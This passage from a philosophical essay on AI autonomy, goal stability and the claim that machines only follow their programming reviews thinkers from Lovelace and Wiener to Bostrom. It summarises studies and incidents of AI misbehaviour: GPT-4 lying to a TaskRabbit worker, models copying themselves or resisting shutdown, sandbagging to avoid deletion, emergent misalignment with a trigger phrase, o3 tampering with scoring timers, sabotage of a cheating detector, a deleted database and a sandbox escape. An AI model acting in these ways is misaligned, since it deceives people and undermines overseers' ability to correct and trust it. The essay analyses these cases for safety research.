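He is right that an AI could keep the same goal in name and still come to behave very differently. He concludes from this that the fear of a paperclip AI is unfounded, but that doesn't follow, because a new interpretation of the goal can be as bad for us as the old one. For example, an AI that decided paperclips had to be usable might keep some paper and a few people to clip it, in whatever conditions made the most clips usable.

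Totschnig's other reason is that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know, he says, that a goal is valid only if it serves some value, and is otherwise "irrelevant and moot". So it would adopt only goals that its values supported. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or a person's own will. Totschnig argues that an AI that discovered values in any of these places would probably change its original goal. He calls this argument incontrovertible.

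Totschnig's argument, however, depends on an ambiguity in "goal". If a goal is something an agent has good reason to pursue, we can always ask what justifies it, but a goal in the functional sense needs only a cause. A chess program pursues checkmate whether or not checkmate is worth achieving. A very intelligent AI might understand that nothing justifies making more paperclips and still make them, much as a smoker may light another cigarette while agreeing that she has no good reason to. Totschnig would have to show that recognising a goal as unjustified changes what the AI does. That would be true of an AI that acted only on principles it endorsed, but the point in dispute is whether an intelligent machine must be like that.

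### Dennis's reply

Replying to Totschnig as a computer scientist, Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, agrees that the finality argument fails, but for a more practical reason. An agent can avoid changing its goal only if it can tell which actions would change it. To predict this perfectly, it would need a model of the world as complex as the world itself, and no agent can have one. For example, a paperclip AI might install an update to make itself faster and then prefer stamps to paperclips.

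Dennis also doubts that real AI systems will always take the action with the highest expected utility. When time is short, a system may do better to accept a good option it can find quickly than to keep looking for the best one. It may also prefer a small, safe gain to a large, risky one. She thinks a system that reasons in such ways might occasionally even change its utility function on purpose. Her argument shows that nobody can count on an AI's goal staying fixed, but not that an AI would reflect on its goal and find a better one, as Totschnig expects. The AI that comes to prefer stamps after an update hasn't chosen its new goal.

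The paperclip scenario also requires a goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Dennis notes that AI planning researchers usually treat a goal as a state of the world that a system either achieves or doesn't, so a paperclip-making system's goal might be to make *enough* paperclips, and it could stop once it had.

Dennis disagrees with Totschnig about what full autonomy requires. An AI whose permanent goal is to serve humanity might make paperclips while people need them, then decide there are enough and turn to something more useful. Totschnig would presumably say that it lacks full autonomy because its highest goal can't change. Dennis thinks many ordinary people would call it fully autonomous, and she sees no obvious reason to say they are wrong.

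She also questions whether a machine's values must come from the machine itself. Programmers already build systems in which a set of values limits how the system pursues a goal. In one design for an autonomous weapon, a separate component can veto a target if attacking it would break the laws of war. If people could impose values on an AI in this way, Dennis says, it might be both fully autonomous and friendly, provided they could specify their values accurately. Nobody yet knows how to do that, but her suggestion shows that full autonomy doesn't imply hostility.

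### Whether reinterpreting a goal is autonomy

Totschnig says we should treat an AI's reinterpretation of its goal as full autonomy "for all practical purposes", because the AI determines what the goal will actually be. Nobody can foresee the interpretation, so the people who wrote the goal lose control of it as much as if the AI had replaced it.

Unpredictability is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make a system self-governing. A coding agent that has to work out what its user meant by "pass the tests" is still trying to follow her instruction. It may interpret her words in a way she never considered, as a new employee might, without evaluating whether it ought to do what she wants. In Kant's terms, its law still comes from outside. He would also call a person who tries to obey the will of God heteronomous, or governed from outside, even if she spends her life working out what God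 wills.

Whether an agent has misunderstood its goal or rejected it also affects how its user can correct it. If it has misunderstood the goal, she may be able to correct it by explaining what she meant, provided that it still tries to do what she meant. If it has rejected the goal, a clearer explanation won't help. An agent that now follows only the literal words of the instruction may also ignore her explanation, even though it has never questioned the goal. Calling all three cases "full autonomy" obscures whether explaining the goal could correct the agent.

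### The hired worker and the model facing replacement

Harari's claim that AI has learned to manipulate people draws heavily on a test of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. In his version, as Quanta Magazine reports it, OpenAI asked the model to solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to check that visitors are human. The model couldn't, so it went to Taskrabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve one. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said no and claimed to have poor eyesight. Harari has told the story on two American television programmes and in The New York Times.

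According to a log in the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, the test began differently. The researchers told the model to hire a human and gave it a Taskrabbit account, a false name and a payment card. A researcher operated the web browser for it. When the model was about to try something that wouldn't have worked, the researcher replaced its reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve captchas. The captcha timed out before the model could submit the worker's last answer, and the researcher ended the test. Harari's version closely follows OpenAI's published account, which, according to Vice, opened with the model already messaging the worker.

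The model came up with the excuse about its eyesight itself. In the log, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make something up. In the Quanta essay, Gefter explains the excuse as a statistically likely thing for someone who can't solve a captcha to say. That may be how the model came up with it, but the worker was still deceived. The false name may also have encouraged the model to pose as a person. So the test is good evidence that a model could produce a lie to complete a task somebody had given it, but not that the model chose the task. The model didn't choose to hire someone either.

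At the Royal Institution in London in July 2025, Hinton described a chatbot that had copied itself to another server after researchers warned it that a different version there would take its place. He concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down".

Gefter traces the story to a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. By her account, the researchers told the model to advance the adoption of renewable energy "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. They also gave it a company email saying that its replacement would no longer pursue that goal. When Gefter asked Hinton about his version, he said he had based it on a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4, so he may have had another test in mind.

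If Gefter has identified the right test, the model had a reason to preserve itself that didn't depend on a wish to live. Its task was to promote renewable energy, and it had learned that nobody would do so once it was gone, so self-preservation was a subgoal. The instructions ruled out every competing consideration, which makes the test a poor guide to what a model would do in an ordinary job. It does support the narrower worry that an agent told to achieve a goal at all costs may refuse to let its owners change their minds.

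### Self-preservation and unclear instructions

Researchers have more recently investigated why models resist shutdown. For *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. They gave each model a simple task and arranged for a shutdown before it had finished. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to complete the task. Some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials even though the researchers had explicitly told them not to.

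Resistance to shutdown depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. Thorstad reports that three leading models resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time without an instruction to allow the shutdown. Adding that instruction reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72 per cent for xAI's Grok 4. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, then gave three leading models even clearer instructions that specified exactly how to comply. None resisted, even when told that a more capable system would replace them.

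If those models had put their own survival first, a clearer explanation of how to shut down should not have made them willing to do it. More likely, they had two conflicting instructions, to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and gave too much weight to the task. This is still a safety problem, since people can't foresee every conflict between the instructions they give. But Thorstad is right to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a single kind of task in which no model could do serious harm.

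Unclear instructions don't explain everything, though. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, tested 15 models in November on 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. They count any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining as self-preservation, and make no claim about what the agent intends. Agents made such attempts in 26 per cent of nearly 7,000 trials. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

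In these cases the agents mentioned their own fate 37 per cent of the time, the task 30 per cent and other people 19 per cent. An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, so Zhang and colleagues changed the scenarios to see which cases became less common. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, cases in which it mentioned its own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of all trials, while cases in which it mentioned the task stayed at 12 per cent. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, the task cases fell by about half and the others didn't change. The two kinds of self-preservation therefore seem to have different causes.

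Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that differed only in who or what would be harmed. Agents that took a short knowledge test gave wrong answers on purpose in 24 per cent of trials when a high score would lead to their deletion, but in 5 per cent when it wouldn't. Loyalty to a task doesn't easily explain that difference. By contrast, a coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of trials, but in 54 per cent when the memory also contained the only copy of a free clinic's notes, apparently for the clinic's sake.

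Zhang and colleagues designed most of these scenarios to put agents under pressure, and their simulated person says nothing once the agent has the decision, so the overall rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, came closer to ordinary use by inserting shutdown requests into software tasks and recorded work sessions. None of the seven models they tested complied in every scenario. Resistance varied widely among the models and reached 11.7 per cent for one model on one set of tasks.

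Cases in which agents seem to protect themselves are the best evidence for Harari's "will to survive", but a model can acquire such a tendency without choosing it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on short written examples that presented its continued operation as worth preserving. In one example, the model answers "Are you alive?" by saying that it isn't alive biologically, then explains what its shutdown would destroy. After this training, the model argued against its own shutdown and replacement in conversations unlike the examples, citing the unfinished work and accumulated knowledge that would be lost. In one reported conversation, it made its case clearly but didn't refuse or deceive anyone.

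## The claim that machines only do what they are programmed to do

People who think AI is harmless could find that experiment reassuring, since the model did only what it had learned in training. The obedience argument also starts from the claim that machines only do what people program them to do, an idea that predates the electronic computer by about a century.

### Lovelace's engine and Turing's surprises

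In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To discourage exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Lovelace accepted that a person could give the engine orders without knowing what would come of them. In an earlier note she explained that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, as long as somebody knew which operations to use. She thought much of its value might lie in results that people could reach only with enormous labour, or not at all. A short order could also set off a great deal of work. Three punched cards, used repeatedly, would do the job of 330 in eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations.

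The mathematician Alan Turing took up Lovelace's remark a century later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed that the machines she knew of gave her no reason to think they could learn, but denied that this settled what other machines could do. He then considered a stronger version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought people who deny that machines can surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Yet someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing who will win from a given position.

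Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a new number. Turing himself could have predicted it, because he had written the rules and could work through them by hand. The developers of a modern AI model can't work out its behaviour from the network in this way, so they have to run it to find out.

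### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

Wiener (1960) attacked the comfort that people took from Lovelace's idea. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* that May, separated two claims. The first is that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. The second is that people keep control of a machine they have made and can interfere with it or change its policy whenever they like. He complained that many people took the first claim as proof of the second and so dismissed the dangers of automation.

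Wiener rejected both claims. His main evidence that machines can be original was a program for playing checkers (draughts) by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. In 1959 Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, had described how it worked. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach by adding up features of the board, such as how many pieces each side had:

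score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + *w*₃*f*₃ + …

Each *f* measures a feature, and each *w* is a weight that sets how much the feature counts. Samuel supplied features he thought might matter, but he didn't know the right weights for most of them. The program found these weights by playing, partly against itself, and after 8 or 10 hours it played better than he did. Wiener said it took 10 to 20 hours.

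Wiener concluded that such programs escape the "completely effective control" of the people who make them. Samuel did lose control of the game, since he could no longer foresee or counter the program's moves, but he could still switch the computer off. Wiener's better argument for the wider loss of control concerned speed. He accepted that people may eventually understand everything a machine does, but they may not understand it until long after the machine has finished. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't sense where his limbs are. Similarly, people may be able to stop a machine but not know that they need to.

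Samuel replied in Science that September. In excerpts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, except in rare malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer specified. He wrote that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

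Samuel was right about his own program's goal. He explains in his 1959 paper that the programmer has to decide whether having more pieces than the opponent counts for or against a position. If the programmer reverses the sign of that term, the program plays "give-away" checkers, in which the goal is to lose one's pieces, and practice only makes it better at losing them. Learning would never change that goal. In Kant's terms, the program is a clear case of heteronomy, since its law comes entirely from outside.

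That provides little comfort, because in the same example one wrong sign produces a machine that gets steadily better at the opposite of what its maker wanted. A similar error occurred at OpenAI in 2019, when researchers were training a language model to write text that people preferred and a code change reversed the sign of the reward. The model learned to write sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out only after the training had finished.

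Samuel's choice between believing in magic and treating human will as an illusion also misses most of Wiener's case. Wiener invited this response in one passage, where he compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves who ended up dominating their Roman masters. But his argument about speed would apply even to a machine with no will. Samuel also makes an important concession when he refers to "subsidiary intentions", because the programmer specifies the rule for deriving them but may never have thought of the particular ones the machine derives.

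### Samuel's later comments

Samuel returned to the subject several times. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he gave his reasons to Fortune magazine. According to Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, he expected programs to modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but people would first have to show them how, and to do that people would have to understand more than the machines did. He admitted one apparent exception. A machine as complex as the brain, built from artificial nerve cells whose connections grow stronger with success, might act independently of people. He thought anyone constructing a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

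In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, which comments on an early paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later worries as "an almost paranoid obsession" and wrote that events had shown them largely unjustified. In *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) called computers "obedient servants" that would learn if people told them how. He also repeated a paradox he had first published in 1962: to make machines that appear smarter than man, "man himself must be smarter than the machine". He considered this the proper answer to people who feared that machines would dominate them.

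Samuel never changed his mind, but developers now build machines differently. In 1959 he compared two ways of making a machine learn. The first was to reward and punish a large, randomly connected network, which he thought might lead to general-purpose learning machines but was far from practical. He chose the second, which was to design a program that could learn only certain specific things. Today's developers use the first approach, training enormous networks by reward, and they can do it without understanding how the finished network works.

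Samuel had expected people's control over such a machine to grow with their understanding of it, and he assumed that they would have to understand it before they could build it. People can now build the machine first, so his reasoning gives grounds for concern. The two decades without a disaster were also weaker evidence against Wiener than they seemed. Wiener had feared machines that learn, and Samuel lamented in the same 1983 talk that AI systems in practical use still hardly learned at all.

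### Present-day versions

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist, makes an argument similar to Samuel's for the Washington think tank CEPA: "Machines don't have intent. They have instructions." When an AI system does something harmful, he says, somebody wrote its instructions badly or didn't think them through. Nobody says a Tesla "went rogue" when it fails to recognise a stop sign. He attributes AI's mistakes to coding errors or to a lack of rules for writing code, and wants safety standards that would make it easier to assign liability.

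In *Artificial General Intelligence* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, calls AI that could match people at almost any mental task an illusion that distracts governments from real problems. He argues that one fallacy behind the idea is attributing goals, desires and a drive for self-preservation to machines that people build and direct. When a system does something unwanted, he thinks the cause is a gap between what people specified and what they meant, which they can close by reprogramming the system.

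Mueller's version is the most useful of the three. Samuel relied on machines' lack of a will and Lewis relies on their lack of intent, much as Searle relied on their lack of real motivation, but we can't predict what a machine will do from any of these. Mueller adds that people can correct a machine that goes wrong. If they can always do so soon enough, there is much less to fear.

### Five meanings of "programmed to"

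A real incident helps to separate the things people mean by "programmed to". Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe a company's AI agent that hit a snag in a routine task in April, tried to solve it, and ended up deleting the company's database along with all the backups. Someone who says that the agent only did what people programmed it to do might mean any of the following:

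1. Code caused the deletion. It resulted from the values in the agent's network, the software around it and the instructions it received, all of which came from people.
2. Someone explicitly instructed the agent to delete the database.
3. Someone intended the deletion, or at least would have approved of it.
4. Someone foresaw that the agent would do it.
5. Someone could correct the agent in time, by stopping it or undoing its work before it did serious damage.

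The claim about causes is true, which makes the whole saying seem undeniable. But it would have been just as true if the agent had repaired the database or written a poem, so it doesn't help predict what an agent will do. It may even be true of people. Burck reports that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought a person was as determinate as a computer, because genes program people at birth and experience programs them afterward. Even if they were right, it wouldn't follow that people are harmless.

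Turing distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, is something a person can know and follow. A law of behaviour, such as a man squeaking if you pinch him, describes what a body does. The agent's code fixed its laws of behaviour, but nobody had given it an explicit instruction, or rule of conduct, to delete the database. Whether a machine acts on instructions also doesn't determine whether it is safe. Agents do many useful things that nobody specifically told them to do, such as installing a library, and people can instruct a machine to do terrible things.

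The claim that machines only do what they are programmed to do is reassuring only if people intend what a machine does, foresee it, or can correct it. If well-meaning people intended everything a machine did, only people with bad intentions would need watching. If they foresaw everything, they could decide not to switch it on. If they could always correct it in time, its mistakes would be no more than a nuisance. One of these conditions can hold without the others. Developers foresee that a chatbot will sometimes make up facts, though they don't intend it to, and they often correct faults that nobody foresaw. An argument for safety could rest on any of the three, but none of them follows from the fact that people wrote the code.

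Programmers have long known that they can't always foresee what a machine will do, even if it does only what it is programmed to do. A writer in Creative Computing (1977) rejected the conclusion that a programmer can accurately predict a computer's behavior, since a program may diagnose its own failures and change itself. The idea of a "coding error" also obscures Turing's distinction between errors of functioning, in which a fault makes a machine depart from its design, and errors of conclusion, in which a machine works as designed but produces a false answer. An engineer who finds no fault in the code has ruled out only errors of functioning.

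### A boat, a coin and some insecure code

In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People understand the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers rewarded the agent for points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

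Specialists call this specification gaming, meaning that the system satisfies the objective as written but defeats its purpose. Mueller's account fits this case well, since the reward differed from what the researchers wanted and they could fix that by rewarding something else. Nobody had intended or foreseen the circling. It did no harm, because the boat was in a game and people were watching.

Closing the gap in the reward doesn't always help. For a 2022 paper on goal misgeneralisation, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on about 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. They then tested the agent with the coin elsewhere. It often ran past the coin to the right-hand end, and it handled the obstacles as skilfully as before.

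The reward matched what the researchers wanted, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But an agent that aimed for the end of the level would have earned the same reward on every training level, so training did not favor one goal over the other. Someone who searched the program for a mistake would have found none. Putting the coin in different places during training reduced the problem, but someone has to suspect the problem to try that remedy. Langosco and colleagues suspected it and designed their experiment to bring it out.

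Both experiments used small, specialised agents. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect in GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading chatbot models. They trained it further on 6,000 short examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were what they called misaligned. These included dangerous advice and the claim that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers to those questions.

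Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't have the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user in the examples had requested for a computer security class. In the second case the insecure code was the same and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed, so the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people insecure code, and to have applied it outside coding too. The researchers hadn't instructed it to do this, and the result surprised them.

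People may get better at predicting emergent misalignment as they study it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment varies considerably from question to question. They also found that a model's internal activity when it reads a question, before the narrow training, can help predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. But they knew what they were looking for, whereas developers who accidentally train a model on faulty data may not. The researchers also tried different learning schedules and found no convincing case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned in general.

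Betley and colleagues' results also bear on correction. In one version of the experiment, the model gave insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. It then gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present but otherwise seemed normal, so testers who didn't know the phrase would have thought there was nothing to correct.

### Cheating on tests

Coding agents now exploit the way they are scored, as the boat did, but with more sophisticated methods. In June 2025 METR reported reward hacking by several leading models on its tests. When asked to make a program run faster, OpenAI's o3 found the answer the scoring program had already computed, returned it as its own, and tampered with the timer so that the work seemed almost instant. It cheated in 39 of 128 runs on research tasks where it could see how the scoring worked, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on METR's more general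 software tasks.

When METR asked o3 afterwards whether such behaviour was what the user had wanted, it answered no all ten times. On one task, telling it beforehand to use only the intended methods made little difference. Raghavan and Schneier suggest that agents act like genies because they don't grasp the unstated context of a request. That explains some accidents, perhaps including the deleted database, but not o3's behaviour, because o3 could tell what users wanted and still did something else.

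Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that learning to cheat can change a model's behaviour much more broadly. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on some of the company's real training tasks, where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. For example, when they asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12 per cent of cases.

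The attempts to correct this model are a good test of Mueller's confidence in reprogramming. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in many tasks where it worked as an agent. Developers who checked only its conversations would have thought the training had succeeded. An odder remedy, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, worked better. It cheated as much as before, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. So Mueller is right that people can often fix these systems, but they may have to find the remedy by experiment, and a failed remedy may appear to have worked.

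Outside the laboratory, there may be no time for experiments. Raghavan and Schneier describe a hacking test in July 2026 in which OpenAI put an unreleased model in an isolated environment. The model escaped onto the internet, broke into another company's systems and stole the answers.

| | Caused by code? | Instructed? | Intended? | Foreseen? | Corrected before serious harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
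| Racing boat | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Coin game | Yes | No | No | Yes, the researchers were looking for it | Yes |
| Insecure code | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| o3 on METR's tests | Yes | No, and sometimes told not to | No | In part, since earlier models had cheated | Yes, when staff reviewed the runs |
| Deleted database | Yes | No | No | No | No, the backups went too |
| OpenAI's hacking test | Yes | Told to hack, but not another company | No | No | No |

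Code caused the behaviour in every case, so it can't explain why some cases ended harmlessly and others didn't. Intention can't explain the difference either, since nobody wanted any of the results. In most of the harmless cases, researchers were watching a system that had little access to anything valuable. People have to arrange and pay for those conditions, which don't follow from the fact that machines run on code.

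### Explanation without a will

People who say that machines only follow their programs are right that we can explain all of these cases without supposing a hidden will. The boat circled because circling earned points, and the coin agent ran right because running right had always worked. Such explanations are also more useful than talk of rebellion because they suggest what to change. The researchers tried telling a model that cheating was acceptable because they were asking what the training had taught it about itself. They probably wouldn't have thought of it if they had believed the model was plotting against them.

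Lewis goes further and says that no machine has ever independently decided to act in its own interests. He may well be right about felt interests, but the *SurvAIval* experiments are evidence against the claim that no system acts to keep itself running unless told to. People need to know about any such tendency before they give an agent access to something important, whether or not the agent has a will.

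Lewis is also right that responsibility stays with people. A builder is liable for a balcony that collapses, even if he didn't intend or foresee the collapse, because he should have checked. A company that trains a model and gives it access to other people's computers is in much the same position. Wiener wouldn't have disagreed. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that machines could get the upper hand, but the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

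Lewis's description of what happens when an AI is said to go rogue, "company accidentally miscodes AI tool", is less accurate than he thinks. Neither Betley and colleagues' training code nor the coin game's reward contained a mistake. If a company sold such a system, the company's fault would be deciding to train it that way or releasing it after too little testing, and a court that looked only for coding errors would not hold the company liable.

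Liability also isn't grounds for reassurance, because it applies only after someone has been harmed. It gives companies a reason to be careful, and it can compensate people harmed by a deleted database, but it would be of little use after a disaster that left nobody to pay or sue.

### The obedient bottle factory

Wiener's factory example shows why being governed from outside doesn't make a machine safe. Suppose the owner of an automatic bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. It makes more bottles than he can sell, and he may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory could ruin him by carrying out his order, even though it has no will, no interests and no goal except the one he gave it.

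A heteronomous machine gets its purpose from outside itself, but that purpose may still be a bad one, the owner may have expressed it badly, or he may be unable to withdraw it in time. Wiener warned that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. He applied the point to nuclear war. A machine built to fight one would have to be trained on war games, because nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning those games didn't match what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

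Some recent writers argue that obedience is the main danger. *The HAL dilemma* (Brookings, 2025) points out that HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, kills its crew by following the logic of its mission. Its real examples include high-frequency trading programs that caused a sudden market crash and YouTube's recommendation system, which promoted controversy because it kept people watching. Its example of military drones that disable communication links in simulations is weaker, because the best-known story of that kind came from a US Air Force colonel in 2023, who later said that it was only a thought experiment.

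The Brookings argument works well against anyone who thinks a machine must rebel before it can do harm. But it uses "obedient" too broadly, just as its opponents use "programmed" too broadly. The commentator says the real danger is "AI doing exactly what we ask". The trading programs and the bottle factory did that. The coin agent did not, because the researchers had asked for the coin, and neither did o3 when it cheated after METR had told it not to. Both systems did what their training had taught them, which is obedience only in the loose sense that everything obeys the laws of nature.

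A machine that did whatever people told it would create another problem, because some people would tell it to do harm. A clerk can refuse to write a false letter, but a perfectly obedient machine would write it for anyone with the password. Developers therefore train their models to refuse some requests, so these models don't simply do what their users tell them.

Obedience to an order to stop does make a machine safer. The owner of the bottle factory could have saved his business with a single command, and nothing in the story suggests that the machinery would have disobeyed, but he lacked the information he needed to know that he should give it. An AI agent that always stopped when told to would still need people who could follow what it was doing quickly enough to stop it before it did damage.

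## The orthogonality thesis and whether it presupposes autonomy

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis and describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", wording he repeats in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. More intelligent machinery in Wiener's bottle factory, for example, might have found cheaper glass and bankrupted its owner sooner. The thesis contradicts many people's expectation that a machine would at some point become too intelligent to go on doing something so pointless.

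"Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. Bostrom imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that nearly every point on it represents a possible agent. For example, an extremely intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent can have a great deal of that skill without being wise or good. He uses "possible" to mean logically possible, and notes that giving a superintelligent agent the goal one wanted might still be hard in practice. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

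### Hume on belief and desire

Bostrom finds support in the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is about to rain will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including facts about right and wrong, without acquiring a new final goal.

Hume may have been wrong that beliefs cannot motivate without desires, and some philosophers think that moral beliefs can. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could still be true. An agent might have a desire strong enough to outweigh any motivation from its beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without forming the beliefs that motivate. Or it might work so differently from us that it had nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

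### One planner with opposite goals

The same planning procedure can serve two opposite goals. Suppose a program controls the gate of a dam above a town. Each day, today and tomorrow, it can open the gate, which lets some water into the streets, or keep it closed. Heavy rain is coming tomorrow, and water will pour over the top of the dam unless the reservoir has room for it. The program predicts the flood depth, *d*, for each of the four possible plans, scores each plan with a function *S*(*d*), and carries out the one with the highest score.

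| Plan | Predicted depth if the forecast includes the rain | Predicted depth if the forecast misses the rain |
|---|---|---|
| Open both days | 40 cm | 20 cm |
| Open today only | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Open tomorrow only | 60 cm | 10 cm |
| Closed both days | 200 cm | 0 cm |

With an accurate forecast and *S*(*d*) = −*d*, the program opens the gate today only, and the town gets 10 cm of water. With *S*(*d*) = *d*, it keeps the gate closed on both days, and the town gets 200 cm. The two programs use the same search and predictions and differ only by a minus sign, much like the ordinary and give-away versions of Samuel's checkers program.

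If the forecast misses the rain, the protective program keeps the gate closed because it predicts dry streets, and the town gets 200 cm. With the same forecast, the destructive program opens the gate on both days, and the town gets only 40 cm. An accurate forecast gives each program the best available result by its own score, so better forecasting helps the town only if the program already has the right score.

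Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that superintelligent agents could have essentially arbitrary goals. His examples include physically possible agents as well as AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that nobody could build in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his list of what someone would have to believe to deny his claim. One item is that nobody could repurpose a superintelligent AI's planning abilities. This is hard to believe, because if a machine could work out the best way to cure any disease, someone could ask it for the best way to spread one and follow its advice. The machine and its user together would amount to a highly intelligent agent with a terrible goal.

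Current training methods also provide some evidence for the thesis. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that developers can train a system to do well by more or less any reward function, as long as rewards aren't too rare. Systems also pursue badly chosen rewards with great skill, as the racing boat did. Dung thinks the reward function determines the system's final goal. That is too simple, because the agent that ran past the coin had learned a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. But that agent also supports the thesis, since it handled obstacles just as skilfully while pursuing the wrong goal. Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward function to teach a system a wide range of real-world tasks. If they couldn't, broad competence would place some limits on an agent's goals.

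### The thesis and the three senses of autonomy

None of this requires operational independence. If an engineer asked the destructive dam program for its plan and worked the gate by hand, the plan would be just as clever and harmful.

The thesis doesn't require Kantian autonomy either. Somebody else gave the dam program its score, and Bostrom explicitly includes agents that pursue "a particular goal set by the programmers". Such an agent is heteronomous and still fits the thesis. Kantian autonomy would be a problem for the thesis, because an agent with that kind of will would recognise a moral law that ruled out many goals, so the thesis most easily fits agents that take their goals as given.

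Biological autonomy is also unnecessary, since the dam program doesn't produce or repair itself. Bostrom argues that intelligent aliens would probably have evolved and so might well care about food, injury or their offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not. He requires only that a goal be suitably connected to the way the agent makes decisions, which is close to the functional sense of "goal".

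In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) uses the biological sense of "autonomy" to argue that language models have no goals of their own, because they are allopoietic and get their goals from users' prompts. He may be right, but a user can put almost any goal in a prompt, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't require a system's goals to be its own.

### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

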